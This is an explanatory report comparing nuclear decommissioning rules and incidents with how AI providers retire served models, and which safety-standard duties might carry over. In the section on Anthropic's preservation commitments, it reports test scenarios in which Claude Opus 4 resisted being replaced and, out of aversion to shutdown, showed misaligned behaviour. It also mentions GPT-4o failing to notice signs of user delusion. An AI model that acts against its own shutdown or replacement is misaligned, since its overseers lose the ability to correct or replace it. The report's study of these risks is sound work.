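The NRC publishes the activities report for comment and holds a public meeting near the plant, but it does not formally approve the report. Until 1996, the NRC had to approve a detailed decommissioning plan before an owner could start major work, and it had to approve any significant departure from that plan in advance (Federal Register, 1996).

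The 1996 rules let owners start sooner but leave the NRC with less control at a stage when mistakes are easier to prevent. The 90-day wait gives the NRC time to object before a crew starts cutting up the most radioactive parts. Formal approval now comes near the end, when the owner has to submit a licence termination plan describing the remaining contamination, the dismantling and clean-up still to do, and the final radiation survey. The NRC again invites comments and holds a public meeting.

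The 60-year limit allows roughly 50 years of storage followed by ten years of dismantling. The NRC allows more time only if public health and safety require it, for example because there is nowhere to put the waste. The eCFR version of Part 53, a newer set of rules for licensing reactors, keeps the same limit.

### Work that the owner may not do

Section 50.82 bans three kinds of decommissioning work. The owner may not do anything that would:

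- prevent the eventual release of the site for unrestricted use
- cause significant environmental effects that nobody has reviewed
- remove reasonable assurance that there will be enough money to finish

The first ban protects the choices of later owners and neighbours. Suppose a company wanted to save money by filling a contaminated basement with concrete. The work would be illegal if it prevented anyone from later cleaning the site well enough for people to live there, even if the concrete made the basement safer for the next twenty years.

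The ban on exhausting the money matters because dismantling often uncovers unexpected problems. An owner with $400 million might spend $350 million removing the reactor vessel and then find contaminated groundwater that costs $100 million to clean up. The owner would be at least $50 million short, with the plant half dismantled.

For this reason, the eCFR also requires each withdrawal to leave enough money in the trust fund to put the reactor into safe storage and keep it there if something unexpected happens. The owner can use 3% of the NRC's generic minimum for planning. Another 20% becomes available 90 days after the NRC receives the activities report, provided the owner has submitted both certifications. To spend more, the owner must first submit a site-specific cost estimate. With the $436 million minimum from the example above, the owner could spend about $13 million on planning and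 then about another $87 million.

The owner also has to report every year on what it has spent and what the rest of the work will cost. If the remaining money won't cover that cost, the owner has to provide additional funding or guarantees. The two functional safety standards have no comparable rule, so a chemical company could follow either one and still run out of money partway through dismantling a plant.

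### When the site is clean enough

A site can qualify for unrestricted use if the radioactivity left by the plant gives people a dose of no more than 25 millirem (0.25 millisieverts) a year. This limit, from eCFR's *Radiological criteria for unrestricted use*, applies to an average member of the group likely to receive the highest dose, which might be a family that farms the land and drinks from a well there. For comparison, Americans receive an average of about 310 millirem a year from natural sources.

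Even after meeting the limit, the owner must reduce the dose further if it reasonably can. But it must also consider the harm that more cleaning could do, including deaths in transport accidents. If removing another thousand truckloads of slightly radioactive soil would probably kill more people on the road than it would save from cancer, the soil should stay where it is.

The NRC ends the licence once the owner has dismantled the plant under the approved plan and a final survey has shown that the site meets the numerical criteria. IEC 61508's decommissioning clause does not include a numerical test.

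### Maine Yankee

Maine Yankee, a pressurised water reactor on the coast of Maine, is an example of how long immediate dismantling can take. Its heat output was 2,700 megawatts, the same as that of the reactor in the funding example. It began operating commercially in 1972 and last produced power in December 1996. In August 1997, its owners decided to close it permanently rather than pay for repairs.

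Dismantling took about eight years. In September 2004, a contractor demolished the concrete containment building with explosives, and in 2005 the NRC released most of the land. Maine had set stricter radiation limits than the NRC, at 10 millirem a year overall and 4 millirem from groundwater. Estimates of the total cost range from about $500 million to $650 million, partly because some include more of the work on used fuel than others.

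The used fuel is still there, in 60 casks on a small site, because the federal government has not provided anywhere to take it. The owners therefore still have a licence, guards and annual costs more than twenty years after they demolished the plant.

### Palisades and the return from closure

Until recently, closing an American power reactor was effectively permanent. The Palisades plant in Michigan is likely to be the first to return to service after being closed for decommissioning. Its single 805-megawatt reactor began commercial operation in 1971 and was licensed until 2031, but its owner, Entergy, closed it in May 2022. Holtec, a decommissioning company, took over the licence and had the fuel removed within weeks, according to World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026). Soon afterwards, Holtec announced that it wanted to restart the reactor.

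By then the NRC had received both certifications, so the licence no longer allowed anyone to operate the plant. The NRC had no ready-made procedure for reversing this. Holtec had to piece one together from existing procedures:

- an exemption from the consequences of the certifications
- licence amendments to restore the technical limits for operation
- emergency and security plans suitable for a working reactor
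- a transfer of operating authority to a company qualified to run the plant

The NRC granted the main approvals in July 2025, and the plant officially returned to operational status the following month.

Besides the paperwork, operators had to retrain and requalify, and inspectors had to check equipment that nobody had expected to use again. The inspectors found extensive cracking in the tubes of the steam generators, the large vessels where hot water from the reactor boils a separate supply of water to make steam for the turbine. Holtec repaired many of the tubes by fitting metal sleeves inside them.

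The company finished its last major restart projects by early July 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters final stage of work before restart* (2026). It began loading fuel at the end of August but paused in September after one fuel assembly tilted over when the loading machine released it. Engineers designed and built a machine in two weeks to retrieve the assembly. In *Palisades nuclear reactor restart continues despite work environment safety findings*, Combs (2026) reported in mid-October that the regulator would allow the retrieval.

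Later that month the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, visited the plant and said it might restart as soon as the end of November (Carmody and Smith, 2026, *Historic Palisades nuclear plant restart may only be weeks away, Energy Secretary says*). It had not restarted by 30 November, when all 204 fuel assemblies were in place and the reactor was in cold shutdown, with its cooling water below 93°C. According to World Nuclear News, Holtec still had to finish testing the control and safety systems, heat and pressurise the cooling water, start the chain reaction and connect the generator to the grid.

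The owners of two other American plants are trying to do the same. Constellation plans to restart the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which closed in 2019. NextEra plans to restart Duane Arnold in Iowa, which closed in 2020. In 2025, Constellation was aiming for 2027 and NextEra for 2029.

Palisades had good conditions for a restart because it had been working until the day it closed, and Holtec changed its mind before dismantling much of it. Even so, the restart has already taken more than four years. If Holtec had cut up the reactor vessel in the first year, a restart would almost certainly have been impossible. An owner who might want a plant back therefore has to decide early and pay to maintain equipment that may never run again.

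### Goiânia: a source that nobody looked after

All these duties depend on the licence holder to carry them out. The International Atomic Energy Agency's report *The Radiological Accident in Goiânia* (1988) describes a private radiotherapy clinic in Goiânia, Brazil, that failed to do so.

At the end of 1985, the clinic moved to new premises. It took one of its radiotherapy machines but left behind another, which contained radioactive caesium-137. It did not notify the Brazilian nuclear authority, although its licence required it to. Others later demolished part of the building, and nobody secured the machine.

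Unlike an X-ray machine, this machine was dangerous even without electricity, because its caesium kept giving off radiation. While it was in use, heavy shielding protected people whenever the beam was off. After the machine had been out of use for two years, the caesium had lost less than 5% of its radioactivity.

In September 1987, two men looking for scrap metal took the part of the machine that held the caesium. One of them broke open the capsule, and they sold the pieces to a scrapyard. The owner noticed that the material inside glowed blue in the dark, and he shared fragments with friends and relatives. Some people rubbed the powder on their skin. Several fell ill within days, but doctors did not recognise radiation sickness at first. About two weeks after the theft, the scrapyard owner's wife suspected the powder and took some of what was left by bus to a local health office. A physicist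 identified it as radioactive the next day.

The authorities checked about 112,000 people for contamination and found it on or in 249 of them. Four people died within weeks. Workers had to demolish seven houses and remove soil from several places.

Safety specialists call such an object an orphan source. In Goiânia the responsible company still existed in the same city, so there was no need to find a new owner or set up a fund. The clinic could have taken the machine with it, arranged its disposal or told the regulator it was there. The agency's report concludes that the licence holder is responsible for the security of a source, and that a regulator's checks do not reduce this responsibility.

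The machine had contained about 93 grams of caesium salt. Cleaning up after it produced about 3,500 cubic metres of radioactive waste.

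## How served AI models are retired today

A company that serves an AI model sets its own terms for withdrawing the model. It publishes those terms on a web page and can revise them. A nuclear plant's owner, by contrast, has to follow a regulator's terms.

Most business customers use a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Each request names a model, so retiring that model can break whatever the customer has built on it.

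### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sorts them into four states: active, legacy, deprecated and retired. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company fully supports and recommends its active models. Legacy models get no more updates, and Anthropic may deprecate them later. When it deprecates a model, it recommends a replacement and sets a retirement date.

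Not every model goes through all four states. At the start of December 2026, none of the listed models was in the legacy state. Claude Mythos Preview had been deprecated since June and had no retirement date.

Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. It announces the date on its website and emails customers who use the model through its own API. Customers who use Claude through a cloud provider should check their dates themselves rather than wait for an email. Anthropic also publishes an earliest possible retirement date for each active model, normally a year after release. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, came out on 9 November 2026 and will not be retired before 9 November 2027.

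A customer can find out what still depends on an old model by exporting a file that breaks down its usage by model and by API key, the code that identifies who is sending a request. The file shows which of the customer's products need work if each has its own key, but if they all share one, it shows only that at least one of them does. The customer still has to work out what each product does with the model's answers and whether anyone's safety depends on them.

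After the retirement date, the API returns a "not found" error. The problem will show up at once in a product that calls the model every minute, but it may stay hidden in one that calls the model only in rare emergencies, like a fault in the idle shut-off on the pressure vessel.

Switching to the replacement can take more than changing the model's name in a program. Many programs also set a "temperature", which controls how much a model's answers vary. Anthropic's newer models reject requests that set it to anything other than the default. A company that had chosen a low temperature to keep answers consistent would have to remove the setting, find another way to get consistent answers, and test the result.

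### How much notice customers have had

The dates that Anthropic has published allow a count of the days between each announcement and the retirement:

| Claude models | Announced | Retirement date | Days' notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 and Instant | 4 September 2024 | 6 November 2024 | 63 |
| Claude 2, Claude 2.1 and Sonnet 3 | 21 January 2025 | 21 July 2025 | 181 |
| Opus 3 | 30 June 2025 | 5 January 2026 | 189 |
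| Sonnet 3.5 | 13 August 2025 | 28 October 2025 | 76 |
| Sonnet 3.7 | 28 October 2025 | 19 February 2026 | 114 |
| Haiku 3.5 | 19 December 2025 | 19 February 2026 | 62 |
| Haiku 3 | 19 February 2026 | 20 April 2026 | 60 |
| Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 | 14 April 2026 | 15 June 2026 | 62 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 June 2026 | 5 August 2026 | 61 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 | 61 |
| Opus 4.5 | 23 November 2026 | 22 January 2027 | 60 |

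Three of the first five announcements gave customers more than 100 days' notice. The last six have all given 60 to 62 days, so the minimum has become the usual notice period.

Customers also need time to test the replacement. Judging by its earliest retirement date, Sonnet 5.5 came out on 28 September 2026, two days before Anthropic announced that it would replace Sonnet 4.5. Customers therefore had about nine weeks to test it. Those moving from Opus 4.5 have more time, because the replacement for Opus 4.5 had apparently been available for two months when the notice came.

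Anthropic's list is less useful as a historical record. It names Opus 4.8 as the recommended replacement for Opus 3, but Opus 4.8 seems to have come out several months after Opus 3 was retired. Anthropic evidently updates old recommendations, which helps customers who switch late. But someone investigating a failed migration could not tell from the list which model Anthropic recommended at the time.

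### OpenAI, Google and Amazon

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models, promises longer notice for most models on its API, with at least six months for generally available models and at least three for specialised variants and image models. Preview models may get much less, such as two weeks. OpenAI can shorten any of these periods for safety or compliance reasons. Some customers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by paying for dedicated capacity.

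Google announces a retirement date once the next stable version of a model is out. As of May 2026, Google Cloud's page on model versions gave no minimum notice period. The company's terms of service include a deprecation period, but Google Cloud's *Generative AI on Vertex AI deprecations* says it covers only the services listed there.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) hosts models from many developers on a service named Bedrock. AWS's *Model lifecycle* covers models that it has launched since 7 September 2026. The terms compare as follows:

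| Company | Minimum notice | Access after the retirement date | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models | Not normally | Anthropic recommends one, and the customer switches |
| OpenAI | 6 months, 3 months or about 2 weeks, depending on the type of model | Dedicated capacity in some cases | OpenAI recommends one, and the customer switches |
| Google Cloud | None on its model page | None on its model page | Google recommends one, and some model names switch automatically |
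| AWS | 6 months for most models, 45 days for others | Only by private arrangement with the model's developer | The customer chooses one and switches |

Bedrock also offers OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which follows OpenAI's terms instead.

Customers do not always get the published minimum notice. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their smaller versions on its API on 14 January 2027. That is 92 days' notice, about half the six months it promises for generally available models. OpenAI gives no reason for the difference on its page. A user complained on OpenAI's developer forum that the shutdown came "without required notice". OpenAI did give six months' notice for GPT-5, which is due to leave the API on 11 December 2026.

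AWS sets its own retirement dates, so the same model can retire at different times depending on where a customer buys it. For older models, AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* promises at least a year on Bedrock, including at least six months' notice. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped working on Anthropic's API on 30 November 2026 but should stay on Bedrock until 8 April 2027. During the last three months or more, the developer may charge a higher price, which gives customers a reason to move early without cutting off those who can't.

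Another exception came in October 2026, when AWS gave customers in some regions as little as 31 days' notice before it ended service for Claude 3 Haiku. It had announced the model's retirement in its main regions in March, so attentive customers elsewhere may have expected it.

Once the notice period has begun, AWS may also cut off an existing customer's access to a model they haven't used for 15 days. This probably frees capacity with little inconvenience to most people, but a product that needs the model only a few times a year could lose it months before the published retirement date.

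### When the host switches models automatically

Microsoft hosts other companies' models as well as its own. Under its terms as of May 2026, a generally available model normally gets a retirement date 18 months after launch, and customers cannot extend it. Microsoft sends a reminder at least 60 days before that date. On the retirement date, it automatically moves most standard customers to a replacement, but customers with reserved capacity must move themselves.

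On 31 March 2026, Microsoft retired two versions of GPT-4o and moved customers on standard regional deployments to GPT-5.1. It had not offered GPT-5.1 on that type of deployment before the move, though customers could normally expect to test a replacement on another type about 90 days beforehand.

An automatic switch keeps the customer's product running, so a customer who missed the emails may not notice that a different model is answering requests. Customers can turn the switch off, but then the product stops working when the model is retired. That may be the better choice if a wrong answer would do more harm than no answer. Google's automatically updated model names can also lead to an unnoticed change of model, because they always point to the latest stable version.

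Microsoft officially picks the replacement only 90 to 120 days before a retirement. It argues that models improve so fast that an earlier choice might be out of date by the time customers switched. That seems fair, but choosing late limits how early customers can start testing the replacement.

None of these companies' retirement terms includes a provider study of how withdrawing a model will affect the people and products that depend on it. The providers advise customers to test the replacement themselves.

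### Anthropic's promise to keep the weights

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) commits the company to keeping the weights of all its publicly released models, and of any model it uses significantly inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. This makes retirement reversible in principle. The company hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point but has not set a date. The commitment does not cover what would happen to the weights if Anthropic went bankrupt.

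Keeping weights is cheap compared with serving a model. Anthropic says the cost and complexity of serving models grow roughly in proportion to their number, which is why it retires old ones to make room for new ones. It gave four reasons for trying to limit the harm from retirement:

- Some models have behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement.
- Some users value a particular model, even if a newer one is more capable.
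- Researchers lose the chance to study past models and compare them with new ones.
- Models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally, which Anthropic considers the most speculative of the four.

The evidence for the first reason comes from tests using fictional scenarios in which Claude Opus 4 faced being taken offline and replaced. The model argued for its own continued existence, especially if the replacement did not share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but when the scenario left it no other options, its aversion to shutdown led to what Anthropic calls "concerning misaligned behaviors". The tests raise a problem that is new to the functional safety standards, because equipment such as a valve does not respond to a plan to remove it.

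Anthropic thinks it can reduce this risk partly through training and partly by handling real retirements in ways models are less likely to object to. It therefore promised to interview each model when deprecating it. The interviewers ask about the model's development and use, and about any preferences it has for future models. Anthropic keeps the transcripts and its own analysis with the weights, but does not promise to act on the preferences.

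Claude Sonnet 3.6 was the first model Anthropic interviewed about its own retirement. Its answers were generally neutral and included requests for a standard interview process and for more support for users who had come to value a particular model. Anthropic then wrote a standard protocol and published a support page. One suggestion on the page is to have Claude review conversations the user particularly liked and write instructions for itself based on them. Anthropic acknowledges there that such methods are limited.

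### What Anthropic did with Claude Opus 3

Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, all paying users of the Claude website can still use the model, and others can request API access, which Anthropic intends to grant liberally. Opus 3 therefore does not fit the company's own definition of a retired model as one that is no longer available.

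Anthropic chose Opus 3 because many users and researchers were fond of its character and found it interesting to study. It has not promised to do the same for other models.

In its interview, Opus 3 expressed interest in sharing its "musings, insights, or creative works" outside conversations with users. Anthropic suggested a blog and gave the model a newsletter for weekly essays, to run for at least three months. Staff review each essay and post it by hand, without editing it, and they set a high bar for refusing to publish one.

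It is hard to know how much weight such interviews deserve. Anthropic warns that the setting, the model's trust in the company, and its confidence that the interview is genuine can all bias its answers. The newsletter took few resources, so acting on the model's answer would have done little harm even if the answer meant nothing. It would be harder to decide whether to act on a request to keep a model running for everyone.

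### GPT-4o: removal, return and retirement

GPT-4o is the best-known case of a provider reversing a retirement. OpenAI released it in May 2024, and it was the default model in ChatGPT for 451 days.

OpenAI began removing GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that there was no deprecation period. ChatGPT switched users' old conversations to the closest version of GPT-5. Businesses that used GPT-4o through the API kept access to it.

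Many users protested, and the next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would bring the model back for subscribers to its Plus plan. On 12 August he announced that all paying users had it again, and that OpenAI would give "plenty of notice" if it ever did deprecate it. The final retirement came in stages:

| Date | What OpenAI did | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | Removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT | None |
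| 12 August 2025 | Finished restoring it for paying users | |
| 13 February 2026 | Retired it from ChatGPT | 15 days |
| 3 April 2026 | Ended business and education customers' remaining access in custom versions of ChatGPT | |
| 14 January 2027 (planned) | Shuts down the remaining versions on the API | 92 days |

OpenAI (2026) explained the February retirement by saying that newer models had more of the warmth and creativity that users had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Fortune (2026) estimated this to be about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. The share must have been higher among people who could choose the model, since the August 2025 restoration was only for paying users.

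There was also a safety argument for withdrawing GPT-4o. A few days before the first removal, OpenAI acknowledged cases in which the model failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Willison, discussing a point raised by the academic Casey Fiesler, noted that ChatGPT ought to be more careful with people who rely on it for personal advice, but that a sudden change could hurt the same people.

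*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) describes smaller changes that OpenAI also made to the service. In September 2025, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system might switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which model the user had selected. OpenAI kept GPT-4o on the API after February 2026, but the newest fixed version there dated from November 2024, so developers could not get a fixed copy of the later version that ChatGPT users had used.

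### What the studies of GPT-4o users found

Two studies examined posts on the social network X with the hashtag #keep4o. One of them, *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026), covered 1,482 English-language posts from nine days around the first removal. About 27% expressed an emotional attachment to the model, such as calling it a friend. About 13% described depending on it for work, and some posts did both. One user who ran a creative business called losing the model without notice "a huge blow".

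Lai also found that how OpenAI made the change mattered. Among posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 28% used the language of rights or consent, compared with 15% of other posts. The figure was 52% for posts that used words such as "forced", but there were only 31 of those.

Wu collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026, a period that includes both removals from ChatGPT. About 22,900 posts gave a clear reason for keeping the model. Of these, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, and 28% argued that nothing else was an adequate replacement. Only 2% of the posts that Wu could classify were mainly about alternatives. The provider had named a successor each time, but many of these users did not accept it as a replacement.

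The two studies show what kinds of loss users reported, but not how common such reactions were or how many users suffered lasting harm. The posts Lai studied came from 381 accounts and those Wu studied came from 6,270, and people who use a protest hashtag are likely to be unusually upset. Some may also have exaggerated for effect.

Wu's study is also a small example of how retiring a model can hinder research. Wu used GPT-4o mini to classify the posts, and OpenAI plans to shut that model down on the same day as GPT-4o. After that, other researchers will probably be unable to repeat the classification with the same model.

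Research on companion chatbots supports this. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) found that nearly 17% of discussions in one Reddit community were about coping with model updates and loss. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a comparison of the reaction to GPT-5 with the earlier reaction of Replika users when that companion app removed its erotic roleplay feature. Both changes upset users, but Replika's users showed more sadness and a stronger sense of loss. This suggests the effect of a withdrawal depends heavily on what people use the model for.

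This evidence is mainly about personal use. Thread titles on OpenAI's developer forum give a hint of what depends on a model in businesses. One developer feared that losing an image model would break a game's visual identity, and another worried about automated voice agents.

### What AI standards ask for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, and two provisions in its *AI RMF Core* (2023) apply directly to retirement. GOVERN 1.7 calls for processes to decommission and phase out AI systems "safely and in a manner that does not increase risks" or make the organisation less trustworthy. MANAGE 2.4 calls for ways to replace, disengage or switch off an AI system whose performance or results are inconsistent with its intended use, and for people who know that this is their responsibility.

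GOVERN 1.7 sets a goal similar to that of IEC 61508's decommissioning clause, but it does not require an impact analysis before removal, authorisation based on the results, or a minimum notice period. It also does not specify whose risks count. A customer could lose something important when a provider retires a model, even if the provider faces no added risk.

The *Govern* section of NIST's accompanying playbook suggests regular impact assessments at key stages of an AI system's life, an inventory of systems, and records of what each system depends on and what depends on it. A provider that did all this would have much of what it needed for an impact analysis. But NIST describes these suggestions as voluntary. It is also revising the framework, so the wording may change.

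The framework also applies to organisations that use other companies' models. NIST asks them to have contingency processes for failures in high-risk third-party AI systems. A hospital that relied on a served model, for example, would have reason to plan for the model's retirement whatever the provider did.

International standards also touch on the end of an AI system's life. ISO/IEC 22989 (2022), which defines AI terms and concepts, includes retirement as a lifecycle stage but contains no instructions for providers. ISO/IEC 5338 (2023) describes lifecycle processes for AI systems, including a disposal process taken from general systems engineering.

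ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, comes closest to requiring an impact analysis. It sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, and auditors can certify organisations against it. The organisation must assess how its AI systems could affect people and society, at planned intervals and when it proposes significant changes. Retiring a widely used model could reasonably count as a significant change. But the standard has no separate control for retirement, so a provider could meet its general requirements without studying each withdrawal in advance. Neither NIST's framework nor any of the three ISO/IEC standards specifically requires a provider to find out who depends on a model before setting its retirement date.

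## Which duties apply to a served AI model

The closest link between the functional safety standards and the AI standards is a table in ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI in functional safety. The table matches the decommissioning phase of IEC 61508 with the disposal process for AI systems in ISO/IEC 5338, but adds no duties. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces the table unchanged.

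Whether an older duty applies to a model depends on why the duty exists and whether that reason still holds. The answers depend mostly on what the model does for the people who rely on it. They are inferences, and a regulator might reach different ones.

### What the model does

A served model can perform a safety function in a customer's product. Suppose a medical helpline uses one to read incoming messages and move urgent ones to the top of a nurse's queue. Withdrawing the model raises risk unless a replacement is ready. If the helpline's software treats a failed request as "not urgent", a message from someone having a heart attack waits behind routine questions.

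A model can also be a hazard itself. It might fail to notice that a user is delusional, as GPT-4o sometimes did, or help someone plan a crime. Withdrawing it lowers that risk, as long as its users don't move to something worse.

A model is often neither, for example when a shop uses it to write product descriptions. Retirement may cost the shop money, but IEC 61508 is mainly about harm to people and the environment. Apart from keeping records, most of the older duties would serve little purpose here.

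One model can have all three roles on the same day, because the helpline, the vulnerable user and the shop send their requests to the same weights. Suppose the model's bad advice injures ten people a year, and withdrawing it without warning would injure four of the helpline's callers. Withdrawal would be better than doing nothing, but the provider could do better still by removing the model from its chat app at once and keeping it available to the helpline for longer. OpenAI is withdrawing GPT-4o in roughly this order, though it has not cited this reason.

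Some uses are harder to place. TR 5469 has an example scheme of usage levels that helps with these. The last column is not part of the scheme, but follows from it:

| Usage level | What the AI does | Likely effect of withdrawing it |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside the safety-related system and can make its decisions | The safety function may stop |
| A2 | Works inside the system but cannot make its decisions, for example when it only looks for faults | Faults may stay hidden |
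| B1 and B2 | Helps engineers develop the system, but does not run in it | The system still works, but engineers may be unable to repeat or check the development work |
| C | Is not part of the safety function but can affect it indirectly | The safety function may have to act more often |
| D | Is separated well enough to have no effect on the safety function | None on the safety function |

Level C is easy to mistake for level D. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes an AI system that helps operators understand how leaked hydrogen is spreading. Its designers put it at level D because an independent shutdown system with a conventional logic solver performs the safety function.

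But TR 5469's example of level C is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act. If the predictions let operators deal with half of all leaks before the shutdown system has to act, withdrawing the AI would double the demands on that system. By the pressure vessel formula, accidents would then be twice as frequent, even though the shutdown system had not changed.

### Whether a large model can meet the standards

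A company that follows IEC 61508 may not be able to give a large model a safety function at all. TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes, which the draft third edition of IEC 61508 calls software technology classes:

| Class | Can engineers show that it is safe enough? | What applies at usage levels A1 to C |
|---|---|---|
| I | Yes, with existing functional safety standards | The existing standards |
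| II | Not with those standards alone, but extra requirements and methods can fill the gap | The existing standards plus the extra requirements |
| III | No | Nothing sufficient was known in 2024 |

At usage level D the class makes no difference, because the AI cannot affect the safety function.

Parts of one system can fall into different classes. The software libraries that run a neural network can be Class I, according to the Bureau of Indian Standards, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III. Engineers can't review a neural network's weights the way they can review a simple formula whose numbers they chose, because the weights are often too complex to understand and need not reflect human reasoning.

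A large general-purpose model probably belongs in Class III for most safety functions, though a narrow task may be an exception. For example, a helpline that uses a model to sort messages can measure its error rate, and a conventional program could also check every message for phrases such as "chest pain". One could reasonably argue that this arrangement is Class II, but that would be much harder to argue for a model that ran a chemical plant.

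IEC's 2025 draft of Part 1 applies to Class I, and to Class II together with ISO/IEC TS 22440, a new technical specification. It mentions Class III only in a note, which allows SILs for the hardware that runs such software. The draft scope of Part 3, on software, mentions all three classes, but its garbled wording leaves it unclear what applies to Class III.

The final text could settle this when it is published. IEC's summary of Part 1 mentions only a clarified scope and references to outside guidance, so a new method for Class III seems unlikely.

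According to BSI, the British standards body, TS 22440 is being written because existing general standards do not fully cover AI in safety-critical systems, which makes AI hard for industries to adopt. Part 1 will contain requirements for use alongside functional safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from DIN, the German standards body. Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, will contain examples. It was still a committee draft when comments closed in April 2026, so the extra requirements for Class II may not be final for some time.

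A company that followed the draft would keep a large model at usage level D or have a conventional safety system provide the protection. The safety function would then still work after the model was retired. But the people running a medical helpline may never have heard of IEC 61508, so a provider can't conclude that nobody relies on its model for safety just because the standards don't support that use.

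TR 5469's scheme also requires a model at levels A1 to C to finish learning before use. By the same reasoning, a company should request a fixed version of a served model instead of a name whose underlying model is updated automatically. The provider will eventually retire the fixed version, so the company still has to plan for a change.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) tries to connect functional safety with frontier models, the most capable AI models. It suggests that the levels in developers' safety policies, such as Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, could be analogous to SILs. The comparison is useful but loose. SILs are about the reliability of protection, whereas the developers' levels depend on how dangerous a model's abilities could be. The developers' levels are therefore more relevant to a model that is a hazard than to one that protects people.

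### Duties before the withdrawal

Up to three companies may share the duties: the provider that makes the model, the cloud host that serves it, and the deployer that builds it into a product. The provider may also be the deployer, as OpenAI is for ChatGPT.

The standards require an **impact analysis** because an owner can remove protection without realising what it does. The same reason applies to AI models, but no single company has all the information. In the helpline example, the deployer knows what happens to a caller whose message isn't marked as urgent, while the provider knows when it will withdraw the model and how the successor differs. The deployer therefore has to study its own product, and the provider has to compare the hazards of the two models and ask customers whether anyone's safety depends on the old one.

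The analysis should also cover effects that outlast the model. *AI Debris* (2026) warns that withdrawing a system does not by itself resolve biased decisions or an organisation's dependence on it, and proposes a decommissioning protocol with actions and evidence for each. If an employer used a biased model to reject job applicants, it has to go back through its records to find the people affected, because switching the model off won't help them.

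IEC 61508's decommissioning duties cover adjacent equipment because systems can depend on each other in ways that are easy to miss. Served models, for example, share computing capacity. When a provider retires a popular model, customers' requests move to the successor and may slow it down for its existing users. The provider or host is in the best position to check for this slowdown.

Deployers need to check that a model and its backup don't retire on the same date. Anthropic set the same retirement date for Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 in June 2026, so a product that used one as the backup for the other would have lost both.

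EASA asks for a list of known operators so that it is clear whom the surrender of a certificate will affect. An AI model's provider likewise needs to know whom a withdrawal will affect. It has an account for every customer of its API, but an account may belong to a software company that sells to the organisation using the model, such as a helpline. A cloud host may also have customers the provider has never dealt with.

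One solution is a register where deployers can declare that a product performs a safety function. The provider and the host could each keep one for their own customers. Each entry should name a person who must confirm receiving the retirement notice, because people often ignore warnings. *When the Model Retires* (2026), a study of open-source applications, cites earlier research in which Java developers largely ignored warnings that parts of a software library were out of date. An old copy of a library usually keeps working, but a request to a retired model fails.

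Authorisation makes a responsible person consider the impact analysis before anyone starts work. This is useful both when a provider sets a retirement date and when a deployer chooses a new model. Someone at the provider presumably approves the date already, so the main change would be to make that approval depend on the analysis. If the model has registered safety uses, the person who checks the analysis should not be on the team that wants to reuse its computing capacity.

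Microsoft automatically switches deployers to a replacement model without their approval, so a helpline that relies on the original model for safety should probably turn off automatic switching and monitor for failed requests.

### Duties during the change

**Protection during the work.** Callers will still have heart attacks while the helpline changes models, just as a plant's hazards continue while a crew works on it. The provider or host can help by serving both models for a few weeks, so that the helpline can run them on the same messages and have a nurse review the cases where they disagree. The helpline also needs a safe response to failed requests, such as an alarm and a queue in order of arrival.

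Users may not notice that a model has been retired. *When the Model Retires* found that some applications caught the error from a retired model and presented it as the model's output. A provider could expose such faults early by refusing requests to the old model for one announced hour, a few weeks before the retirement date. This would work much like a proof test on a valve. Registered safety users should be able to opt out, since even an hour without the model could hurt someone.

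**Revalidation.** Only the deployer can confirm that the whole product still works. This check is even more important when replacing a model than when replacing a valve. A new valve of the same type should behave like the old one, but a successor model may misread messages that its predecessor handled well, even if it is better on average. According to IEC, the third edition of IEC 61508 will add software requirements on regression testing, which means repeating earlier tests after a change to check that nothing has stopped working.

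Suppose the helpline wants to be 95% confident that the new model misses fewer than 1% of urgent messages. It tests the model on n urgent messages, and the model misses none. The helpline then needs

0.99^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ 299.

To show a miss rate below 0.1%, the helpline would need 2,995 test messages that resemble the real ones, and a small charity may not have that many. A provider could help by publishing known differences between the models, but it can't do the test for the helpline.

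If the model takes actions, the tests should cover those actions too. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that measures such as the rate of unsafe actions and whether someone can interrupt the system could serve as evidence in a functional safety analysis.

### Duties that may last longer

A model rarely needs to be transferred to a new holder, because its customers can usually switch to another model. Airlines, by contrast, need a transfer to keep orphan aircraft flying. A transfer would matter more for a model if its provider went bankrupt and hundreds of products were about to fail on the same day.

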